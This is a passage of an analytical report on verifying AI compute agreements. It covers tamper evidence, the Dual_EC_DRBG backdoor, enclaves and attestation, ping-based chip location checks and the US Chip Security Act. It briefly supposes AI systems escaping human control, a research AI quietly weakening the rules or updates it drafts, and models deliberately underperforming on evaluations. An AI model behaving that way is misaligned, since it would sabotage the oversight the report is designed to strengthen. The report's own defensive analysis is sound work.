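| Remote attestation | Using existing commercial features: near-term | Against a state that holds the chip: requires R&D |
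| Licences for large training runs | Developers report their own figures: currently deployable | The chip enforces the licence: requires R&D |

A plan that describes remote attestation as "near-term" may be right about the easier version but wrong by years about the harder one. A reviewer should ask which version the plan refers to.

Ansari then matches the mechanisms to four settings: regulation within one country, an agreement between two states, a treaty with an inspection body, and voluntary self-regulation by industry. A domestic regulator can verify a lot using cloud providers' billing records and customer identity checks. A treaty needs chips that count their own operations, proof of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches, all of which still require R&D. Physical inspection is one of the few mechanisms that suit a treaty and are ready now. These ratings are one researcher's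 judgement of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that secret projects may be further ahead.

### Physical access and evidence of tampering

According to Ansari, RAND found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 serve customers who share cloud hardware and do not protect the chip from physical attack. No known design is certain to withstand attack in a state's laboratory, so Ansari settles for tamper evidence against states. This follows the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to ensure that cheating leaves traces they can find. Baker and colleagues accept tamper evidence for secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, but say that relying on it requires random inspections.

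The chance that an inspection includes a tampered chip depends heavily on how many chips inspectors examine, and the phrase "a random sample of chips" doesn't specify a number. Suppose a state has 10,000 chips in ten halls and tampers with 100 of them. Those 100 would need about 116 days at full speed to reach the cap. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100, but if they examine only 30, the chance is 26%.

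The state could instead tamper with 1,000 chips and finish in 12 days. The inspectors would almost certainly discover this at their next visit, but by then copies of the weights could be anywhere. Tamper evidence is therefore a sound choice if inspectors can reach the chips, the prospect of exposure deters the prover, and there is still time to respond after a late discovery.

Relying on tamper evidence alone gives weaker protection when inspection comes too late or never happens. Inspectors will never see the evidence on a smuggled chip. Someone who copies a signing key can forge reports long before the next inspection. An AI that expects to be beyond human control by then has little reason to care what inspectors find. In these cases the chip also needs tamper resistance, such as a circuit that erases its keys when someone opens the case, even if a good laboratory could eventually defeat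 it. A chip with a factory flaw may show no sign of later interference, so the verifier has to compare it with its design.

Changing "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident" in a draft can thus be sensible or can seriously weaken the requirement, depending largely on whether the same draft adds a right to inspect.

### Misses, false alarms and missing evidence

Ansari reports that, in cooperative conditions, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use. Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time about both training and other jobs, and that 10 jobs in 10,000 are undeclared training. It would flag nine or ten of those jobs and about 500 others, so 98% of its alarms would be false. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for power monitoring alone.

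A verifier with 500 false alarms will be tempted to make the software less sensitive, which increases the number of misses. A second check that takes little effort is usually better. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in a limited area, and a temporary halt to the cluster, to partial penalties. The requirements should set a deadline for each step so that a prover can't keep clarifying until the run is over.

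An agreement needs a rule for missing evidence, because a chip that stops responding may be broken, stolen or running forbidden workloads. If the verifier presumes innocence, the prover benefits from losing records, but if it treats every gap as a violation, ordinary breakdowns will cause diplomatic crises. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. For ordinary gaps, the verifier could count unexplained chip time as forbidden training at full speed, and stop counting a broken chip once an inspector has examined it.

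The verifier must then decide how much unexplained time to allow. For the state with 10,000 chips, an allowance of 1% would be about 3 × 10^24 operations a year, three times the cap. A percentage allowance also grows with every chip the prover buys. A fixed allowance of 5 × 10^23 operations, half the cap, would be 0.16% of what this state's chips can do in a year. Existing sensors may not be that accurate. If they are not, the verifier should say so and propose more inspections or a higher cap, rather than quietly adopt the 1% allowance.

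### Where the constants come from

Some requirements contain numbers whose effect nobody can judge by looking at them. The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that turns a short secret into a long stream of unpredictable numbers, which other programs use to make keys. NIST approved it in 2007, according to Cloudflare's *How the NSA (may have) put a backdoor in RSA’s cryptography* (2014).

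The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator multiplies both points by its current secret number, *s*. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of *s*Q and uses a coordinate of *s*P as its next secret number.

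Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Then:

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

That person can recover *s*Q from the output by guessing the few missing digits, then multiply it by *d* to get the next secret number and predict everything the generator will produce. Nobody without *d* can do this, so the generator works as described against everyone else. The standard did not explain where Q came from.

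In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a cryptography conference that such a *d* must exist, but they did not claim that anyone had it. The generator stayed in the standard and in commercial products. Cloudflare repeats the allegation that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, paid the security company RSA to use it. Inc. Russia recounts that NIST dropped the generator from its recommendations only after Edward Snowden's leaks linked the NSA to the weakening of standards. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, treats the backdoor as established fact. The circumstantial evidence is strong, though nobody outside the agency has produced *d*. The generator survived for years after the 2007 warning largely because critics had to prove that the constants were bad, when the burden of proof should have been on its sponsors.

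NIST's elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, aroused similar suspicion. NIST adopted them in 2000, using "seed" numbers from the NSA. A program scrambles each seed with a hash function, which is practically impossible to reverse, and uses the result to set one of the curve's coefficients. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the NSA did not explain the seeds. The best available story was that an employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke about a pay rise. Weis's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* quotes a 2019 letter in which NIST said it had no documents on the matter.

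In October 2026, an internal Claude model found the answer in less than half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that the NSA's engineers had started from the computer's clock. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that the ten recovered start times all fall between May 1997 and April 1998. Valsorda confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing a separate program that follows the same procedure.

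When Valsorda offered a reward for the answer in 2023, he noted that the standard had described the curves as "verifiably at random". Anyone could check that a seed produced a given curve, but not how the NSA had chosen the seed. Someone who knew of a secret weakness in one curve in a billion could have tried seeds until a weak curve appeared. Using the clock leaves far fewer seeds to try, since a year has only about 32 million seconds. That makes a backdoor much less plausible, although the NSA still had a little choice over which seeds to use. Valsorda found about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has explained why the NSA skipped the others.

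For years, outsiders could not tell the suspect constants from the innocent ones by their documentation. Robinson (2026) observes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that doubt about the seeds reduced trust in the curves, even though the engineers had apparently just forgotten what they did. A missing derivation is therefore poor evidence of bad intent but a good reason to reject a constant.

Every constant and threshold should have a public derivation, a procedure with reasons for each step that an outsider can follow to reach the same number. Bitcoin's curve comes close to this, because two small fixed numbers define it and leave little room for manipulation, as Inc. Russia notes. Someone could still try many simple formulas and publish the one whose result suits them best, so the team should publish the procedure before anyone runs it.

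A derivation also shows when a threshold is out of date, which someone who had only the final number could not tell. The sample of 300 chips follows from the cap, the speed of the chips, the size of the stock and the 95% target. If chips become twice as fast, a violator needs only 50 to reach the cap in the same time, and the inspectors must examine nearly 600.

### One rule, two requirements sheets

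The two sheets below are for the same rule and the same state with 10,000 declared chips.

| Item | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No model has had more than 10^24 operations of training without approval | No declared run has used more than 10^24 operations of training without approval |
| Adversary | The state that hosts the data centres, and any AI that runs them | The companies that own the data centres, and any AI that assists them |
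| Physical access | Unlimited time with the chips in a well-equipped laboratory | Unlimited time with the chips over any network connection |
| Tampering | Leaves evidence; every 90 days, inspectors examine 300 chips that they select at random | Leaves evidence; every 90 days, inspectors examine 300 chips that the operator selects at random |
| Misses | At most 10%, in trials where a skilled team hides violations | At most 10%, in trials where a skilled team reviews past violations |
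| False alarms | At most one a year after follow-up | At most one a year before follow-up |
| Missing evidence | Unexplained chip time stays below 5 × 10^23 operations a year | Unexplained chip time stays below 1% of operations a year |
| Constants | Outsiders have reproduced each derivation | Outsiders have received each derivation |

The word "declared" weakens the claim most, because it excludes hidden clusters and spare chip time. Some of the other changes make one another harder to notice. A limit on false alarms before follow-up forces the verifier to make its alarms very insensitive, which should raise the miss rate. But the weak version measures misses only on past violations, which are probably easy to detect, so the miss rate may still look acceptable.

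Most of the changes have an innocent explanation. Operators know which chips they can spare, for example, and engineers often write tolerances as percentages. A reviewer will also rarely have both versions to compare, so it helps to work out the largest violation that would still satisfy every line of the sheet. Under the weak version, the state could run about 3 × 10^24 operations of forbidden training in unexplained time on its declared chips, and any amount on chips it never declared.

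## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

Chips under a treaty would normally stay in the prover's buildings, so a verifier abroad would depend heavily on evidence that the chips produce. Remote attestation and secure enclaves are meant to make that evidence trustworthy, and companies already use both. According to CNAS, Google remotely checks the chips in its data centres, and many video games use a small security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

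### How a chip proves what it is running

Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes the procedure for Nvidia's H100 in detail. The essentials are similar for other devices:

1. In the factory, Nvidia burns a different private key into each chip, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the chip can make one. This rules out imitation chips.
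2. At start-up, fixed code in the chip measures the first piece of software by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. Each piece then measures the next before starting it, because software that is already running could give a false hash for itself. This rules out altered software that leaves no record.
3. The verifier sends a random number of at least 128 bits. The chip puts the number and the hashes into a report and signs it. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible numbers, so the prover can't prepare answers in advance. This rules out replaying a report from a day when the chip was running the right software.
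4. The verifier checks the signature and then a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that each vouch for a key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of Nvidia's system, counts five, ending with Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier also checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. This rules out keys that the prover invented and keys that Nvidia has withdrawn.
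5. The verifier compares the hashes with a list of values for approved software. This rules out a genuine chip running software that nobody approved.

A report that passes every check shows that a genuine chip started approved software and could respond at the time of the check. The approved software may still have flaws. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of how to govern machine identities, adds that a regulator needs evidence of what an AI agent can do as well as evidence that it runs on verified hardware.

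The comparison with the approved list can fail even when nobody has tampered with the chip. Nvidia's H100 generation has a repair feature that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. Nvidia warned that this changes the chip's measurements and causes older drivers to report a mismatch. The proper remedy is a newer driver that recognises the repair, but a team in a hurry might instead ignore all mismatches of this kind. Nertney describes a policy setting that lets a verifier accept known mismatches. A reviewer should therefore ask for the list of exceptions, with a reason and an expiry date for each.

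An Nvidia server usually checks the attestation and sends the customer a signed result. This is convenient for a hospital renting a few chips, but a treaty inspectorate using the same arrangement would rely on a company's judgement. The inspectorate should run the checks on its own machines, against its own approved list.

### What an enclave adds

Attestation mainly describes what happened at start-up. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read and change any program's memory, so whoever controls the operating system could alter an approved program after it starts. In an enclave, the processor blocks that access, an approach the industry calls confidential computing. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer.

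The processor also encrypts data on its way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. In Intel's design, the basic key comes from a random value fixed in the processor at manufacture and another that changes when the machine restarts, and software cannot read it. Encryption hides the data, but detecting changes requires a further check value stored beside each small block of memory. Intel (2026) states how far the protection goes in a technical paper from April:

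| Protection of memory | Against software attack | Against physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping contents secret | Yes | Partial |
| Detecting changed contents | Yes | None in the basic mode, partial in the stronger one |
| Detecting old contents that someone has put back | Yes | None |

On AI servers, the enclave has to include the AI chip as well as the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote party checks reports from both, and that the AI chip releases the keys for the encrypted session only after its attestation succeeds. The H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package, because Nvidia considers the package secure against common physical tools.

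Until recently, enclaves on AI chips were too small for serious training. Ansari called the lack of support for several chips at once the central limitation, but newer hardware provides that support. Nvidia's Blackwell generation encrypts the links between up to eight chips. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, went into full production in 2026. Nvidia says it extends one enclave across a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. The hall of 1,000 chips would need 14 such racks.

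Large enclaves are harder to check. The programme of CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, lists a talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of chips and switches as one trusted system. If each of the 108 processors in a rack gave a false alarm once in a thousand checks, about one rack check in ten would fail. The verifier would then be under a lot of pressure to accept exceptions.

### Testing a model without seeing it

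Suppose a government agency wants to test whether a company's model would help someone make a biological weapon, but the company will not share the weights and the agency will not share its questions. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons for keeping the questions secret: they may themselves contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knew them could train the model to pass.

The company and the agency first agree on a short program that loads the model, runs it on the questions, scores the answers and outputs "pass" or "fail". Each side reads the program and computes its hash. The program then starts in an enclave, and each side sends its own random challenge and checks that the signed report contains the right hash. The company sends the weights and the agency sends the questions only after these checks pass, both encrypted so that only this enclave can decrypt them. The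 program runs the test, releases the signed result and erases the keys.

Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of exchange, in which both sides inspected the code and then ran it on private data from both. Harack thinks companies and oversight bodies could use this approach at scale today.

If the short program also logs the model's answers "for debugging", the company may be able to work out the questions. The result should include a hash of the weights, so that the agency can later check whether the company has released the same model. IFP, a US think tank, points out that today's evaluations give little assurance that the tested model is the one in use, or that nobody changed it afterwards. An enclave can't improve a poor test or stop a model from deliberately doing badly.

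Secrets can also leak through side channels, which are side effects of a computation such as its timing. Responding to research on such leaks, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the enclave can prevent them if its programmers follow Intel's guidance. AMD's *SNPeek* classes similar leaks as outside its threat model, though AMD has added some protective features to newer processors. A specification that makes "the platform" responsible for side channels may therefore leave nobody responsible, so the agreed program needs its own side-channel requirement and test.

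### Protection from the owner

Commercial enclaves protect a customer's data from remote attackers or from the cloud company that hosts it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, explains that enclaves are designed to resist software attacks, so anyone relying on one must separately assess the physical security of the machine's location. A bank can usually trust a large cloud company's building, because the company would lose its business if its staff tampered with the machines.

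An enclave used for governance has to protect the verifier from the machine's owner, who has physical possession of the machine and years to attack it. The owner may also benefit from a false report, because the report concerns the owner's own compliance. Cheat prevention in video games is a closer parallel than banking security because the suspected cheat also owns the machine, but few players have the kind of laboratories a state could use to attack the hardware.

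Academic teams showed in 2025 that attackers with physical access can defeat the current enclaves of Intel, AMD and Nvidia (Georgia Tech, *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*).

Intel and AMD replied that their products had never covered such attacks. Intel said that it had published this limit in 2021 and would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It also said that an optional mode on newer processors gives additional protection against some of the attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated this position after a further result in October. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announced no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets out Nvidia's threat model,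 which includes "basic physical attacks" and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Many buyers may expect that, but manufacturers promise much less in their documents. For a treaty, it hardly matters who is right, because the manufacturers say they did not design these products to withstand a determined owner.

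New hardware in 2026 has improved scale more than it has helped with this problem. Nvidia presents the Vera Rubin rack as protecting a customer from other customers and the cloud provider. Intel's April 2026 paper still describes only the partial physical protection in the table above.

A feasibility report could misuse these facts by citing the wide use of enclaves as proof that treaty verification is nearly ready, or the manufacturers' replies as proof that physical protection is impossible. The replies don't prove this, because "out of scope" describes a commercial decision. In December 2025, for example, AMD issued fixes for another flaw that requires physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the flaw falls outside the threat model. IFP argues that companies are unlikely to build stronger hardware on their own, and proposes a publicly backed programme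 of about $30 million over three years.

Another solution is for the owner to give up sole possession of the machine. Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. This would suit model evaluations particularly well, because they need few chips. One Vera Rubin rack in a jointly guarded room could test even a very large model, since its AI chips have about 20 terabytes of fast memory, enough for ten trillion weights at one byte each. Few states would move the thousands of chips that training needs into a shared building, so the mismatch is much more serious for monitoring training than for evaluating a finished model. Even for evaluations, Harack would trust current enclaves with commercial models but not with state secrets.

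### The choices that decide strength

Nvidia writes and signs all the firmware on its AI chips, and verifiers check every attestation report against its root certificate. Anyone who controlled the root key could create an identity for a chip that does not exist. A Chinese verifier would be unlikely to trust an American company with this much control, and an American verifier would have the same doubts about a Chinese company. Baker and colleagues want chipmakers to adopt open, thoroughly vetted designs.

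In a strong form of remote attestation, both sides watch the factory create the keys, and neither can use the root key alone. They also keep a register of every chip's certificate. Without this register, a valid report shows only that some genuine chip signed it, perhaps in another building. Checking where the chip is takes further evidence. In a weakened form, a reviewer would see a certificate chain that ends at one company, possibly one subject to the prover's own laws, and would have only that company's word that the factory destroyed its copies of the private keys.

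**Is physical attack in scope?** A strong specification states what equipment and how much time the attacker has, and what the chip must do when someone opens it. If current hardware cannot meet that requirement, the specification should add guards, seals and inspections. A weakened specification often still sounds reassuring. It might list "protection against physical attack" but limit this to basic attacks in an appendix, or cite a certificate that a laboratory issued for a different threat model. A specification with neither the requirement nor the added protection describes an ordinary commercial enclave.

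When a manufacturer fixes a flaw in its software, the old version still has a valid signature. If an owner can reinstall that version, the flaw returns. Engineers call this a rollback. To prevent it, the chip can store a minimum version number that can only increase, and the verifier can remove the old version from the approved list. AMD's notice about its December fixes lists the corrected versions and a status bit that helps a verifier recognise a patched processor. Nvidia's design also helps because the chip derives its report-signing key partly from its firmware measurements, so different firmware produces a different key.

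A weakened specification may require only that software "carry the manufacturer's signature", with no minimum version. Another sign of weakening is a list of approved versions that has grown for years without any removals. This may be innocent, because removing an old version can stop machines whose owners have not updated them. A strong specification sets a deadline for updating and defines what happens to machines that miss it.

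Someone must be able to declare a stolen key invalid, and the verifier must learn of it quickly. Nertney warns that sites without an outside connection may rely on outdated revocation data. Suppose the hall of 1,000 chips gets a new revocation list only at inspections every 90 days, and a flaw exposes the keys of all its chips the day after an inspection. The verifier could accept false reports for almost three months, long enough for the hall to perform nearly eight times the computation that the treaty allows.

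A reviewer should look for a maximum age for the revocation list and a rule for when its server does not answer. A weakened specification might let the check pass in that case. Revoking a whole generation of chips is harder, because the verifier would lose its evidence from every hall that uses them and might prefer to keep accepting doubtful reports. The specification therefore needs a fallback, such as more inspections until replacements arrive. It should also require both sides' consent for mass revocation, because otherwise one side could revoke chips to disrupt the other's data centres.

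Every enclave needs updates to fix flaws, but whoever can approve an update can also remove the enclave's protection. A weak check on updates can also undermine that protection. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's signature check for microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor, used an insecure hash, so processors could load malicious microcode.

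Under a strong rule, each side examines the source code, builds the update independently, confirms that the hashes match and signs the update. The chip rejects any update without both signatures. This takes time, so urgent fixes need a faster procedure, which is probably where a weakened rule is easiest to find. For example, an "emergency" procedure might need only one signature, have no time limit and account for most of the past year's updates. If a research AI writes the updates, the reviewer should also check that it has no access to the signing keys and does not run the software that compares the hashes.

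## Checking where chips are

Attestation doesn't show where a chip is, so the verifier also needs a way to locate it without relying on the owner's word. The leading proposal is to measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return.

### How delay limits distance

The verifier first sets up landmarks, which are servers at known places, usually in commercial data centres. Each check, or ping, then has four steps:

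1. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. The verifier calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to go there and back. If *T* is the round-trip time, *t* the time the chip spends processing, and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance *d* satisfies:

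*d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *t*)/2

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply after 8 ms. Even if processing took no time, the chip is at most 200 km/ms × 8 ms / 2 = 800 km from Singapore. It therefore can't be in Shenzhen, in southern China, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms even through a perfectly straight fibre.

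An owner can't reduce the delay below this minimum, because the chip can't sign a random number before the number arrives. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near. But the owner can add delay, which makes the chip look further away, so a slow reply proves very little. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early study of the method by a US think tank, notes that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms on average. That is slightly longer than a round trip between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a reply after 356 ms could have come from anywhere on Earth.

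The result depends on the values that the verifier chooses for *v* and *t*. It would be a mistake to assume a speed below 200 km per ms because internet traffic usually takes indirect routes, since a private fibre line can be much faster than the public internet. Radio signals are faster still, at almost 300 km per ms, the speed of light in a vacuum. No equipment can send signals faster than that, but IAPS's trials with real network times suggest that if the verifier used this speed, chips that are where their owners say they are would often fail the check, perhaps more than half the time.

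The processing time matters just as much, because each millisecond the verifier subtracts shortens the calculated distance by 100 km. If the verifier allowed 20 ms for a signature that takes almost no time, a chip in Shenzhen that answered after 28 ms would appear to be within 800 km of Singapore. The safe choice is to subtract only the shortest time signing could take, or nothing.

### The acceptance limit

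The verifier sets an acceptance limit, the longest reply time that counts as a pass. With a limit of 30 ms, the Singapore landmark would accept any chip within 3,000 km, including one in Shenzhen. The check would then be useless against smuggling to southern China, even if the key were safe, the clock exact and every signature genuine.

Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem. Chips in Malaysia would all pass, and the false-alarm rate would look excellent. An engineer could also choose 30 ms in good faith, by measuring honest chips on a busy network and picking a value that nearly all of them meet. The limit should instead come from the map:

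| Place | Approximate distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip in fibre | Shortest round trip at 300 km per ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Hainan, China's large southern island | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

A limit of 25 ms would exclude a chip in Shenzhen but not one in Hainan, which is nearer. A limit just under 13 ms would exclude both, even if the smuggler had a radio link, and the honest chip that answers in 8 ms would still pass. If many honest chips exceeded that limit, the right response would be to add a landmark closer to them. The acceptance tests should also include a chip that is too far away, or a simulation of one, to confirm that the check rejects it.

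### Why satellite positioning does not serve

A phone finds its position from satellite signals, and a chip with a receiver could in principle do the same. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that these signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. Civilian GPS is also unencrypted and easy to fake. IAPS cites one spoofing demonstration that cost about $200 and another in which researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong.

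A chip that relied on GPS could report a false position even if nobody had tampered with it. With a ping, the verifier makes the measurement and has to trust only the chip's signature and the landmark.

### What a ping cannot show

Pings are much better at ruling places out than at finding a chip. The 8 ms reply fits Kuala Lumpur, but it also fits Singapore and much of Sumatra. Ruling places out is enough for an export rule that only forbids certain countries, at least when the chip is far from their borders. IAPS gives the harder case of Gdansk in Poland, which is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. To tell them apart, a verifier would need a reply-time limit of 1 ms or less, and delays from ordinary network equipment could take up much of that.

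A treaty needs more precision, because its inspectors want to know that the 1,000 chips are in the declared hall. A landmark in the same city with a 1 ms limit would show only that the chips are within 100 km, so the prover could move them to a hidden hall across town and still pass. Pings can help show that chips have not left the country, but inspectors have to confirm which building they are in.

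Verifiers can combine several landmarks to estimate a position, but an owner who adds delay can distort the estimate. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which such delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A fixed acceptance limit avoids this problem because a delayed reply fails. In another study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimate by about 700 km. Under a treaty, the most useful landmarks would be inside the prover's own territory, so both sides would probably have to guard them.

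A chip can't reply to a ping if it is switched off, in a shipping crate or in a data centre with no outside connection. A missing reply may therefore have an innocent explanation, but it may also mean the chip has been smuggled, because a smuggler has no reason to let it reply. In the Malaysian smuggling case, regular pings might have stopped getting replies. That would have been a valuable warning, but only if someone had been required to act on it.

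The method also depends on keeping the chip's key secret. IAPS expects pings to deter companies that fear exposure, but not to stop a determined state that doesn't mind being caught. It compares the method to a spam filter, which is worth having even though skilled senders get past it.

### Recognising a chip without a key

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying the hardware itself. Most AI chips are GPUs, and each GPU has a measurable pattern, or fingerprint, that differs even from those of other GPUs of the same model. The verifier would record each chip's fingerprint in advance and look for it during the location check, so someone who had stolen only the key could no longer impersonate the chip.

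The proof of concept recognised previously fingerprinted GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising, but a small test can't reveal a low error rate. Suppose that, for any given chip, one other chip in 10,000 has a fingerprint close enough to pass for it. A test on 50 chips probably wouldn't show this, yet a state with 10,000 chips would have about a 63% chance of owning one that could stand in for a particular missing chip.

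Larger trials would have to show how often different chips have matching fingerprints, and whether a chip's fingerprint survives heat, age, repairs and new software. They should also include a skilled team that tries to imitate a fingerprint. If measuring the fingerprint takes several seconds, it can't be part of an 8 ms reply, and the verifier needs some other proof that the chip with the right fingerprint is also the device that answered quickly. For chips already in use, someone has to record the fingerprints before those chips go missing.

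### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to making some form of location check compulsory for exported AI chips. As introduced in May 2025, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require chips to have location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

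Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered for the House defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Secretary 210 days to report on possible methods and a year to issue a final rule. Controlled data-centre chips that companies export, or move within or between foreign countries, would then need a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo and any others the Secretary adds.

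The definition accepts several methods:

- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable
- pings from a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware
- other methods, or combinations, that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

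"Attestation" here means a statement by the company, not a signed report from the chip. A US company must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips. Accepting a company's word may be reasonable for a large American cloud provider with its own buildings abroad, but it is much weaker evidence than an inspection if the company is careless or dishonest. A company could comply with the law without its chips ever responding to a ping, so anyone relying on the law needs to check which method applies to the chips.

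The June text also states that it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, which turns a chip off remotely, or geofencing, which stops a chip working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The rule would therefore have to rely largely on the key protection that chips already have. It would not apply to chips in the United States, so a treaty binding both sides would need further measures.

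A comparison with House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, shows how a requirement can soften during drafting:

| Provision | July 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Enable reliable verification of whether someone has diverted the chip |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The final rule may require a report when a check fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip |
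| Improved mechanisms | The Secretary must require those found appropriate | The Secretary may require those found appropriate |
| Cybersecurity | No duty to require anything that may "undermine" it | No duty to require anything that may "meaningfully undermine" it |

Some of the new wording is arguably better. Under the June text, a failed check can trigger a report, whereas the earlier duty applied only once a licence holder had credible information. But the change from "must" to "may" lets whoever writes the final rule decide how to respond to a failed check. Politicians made these changes in public, and a wish to give industry flexibility is enough to explain them. If a research AI had drafted the rule, the same small wording changes would deserve close attention.

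The Senate put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill. As of November, the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final package. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bill had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the package before the Act could become law, and the final wording may differ from the June text.

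### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could serve as one such mechanism. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

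TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers. It reads operating data without changing anything and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. This confirmation isn't available on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but the program still works there. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the service estimates location partly from communication delays.

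The announcement matters because Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. However, 100,000 chips are only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count, and the figure doesn't show how well the tool detects diversion. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would start or exactly how audits would check location. Without the acceptance limits and landmark positions, an outsider can't tell whether the check resembles the 13 ms version or the 30 ms version.

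Nvidia also profits from selling the chips it would be checking, so a regulator should be able to send its own challenges and see the raw reply times. Even an accurate location would not show who is using the chip, because a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing anything. A separate US rule on remote access, in force since November 19, addresses that problem.

### Cost, privacy and security

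IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *The Chip Security Act*, a supporting analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a typical design with a dozen or more landmarks. Customers and resellers would bear other costs. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that resells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, who worries that the new US export rules will slow business with honest, fully vetted customers. But he would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

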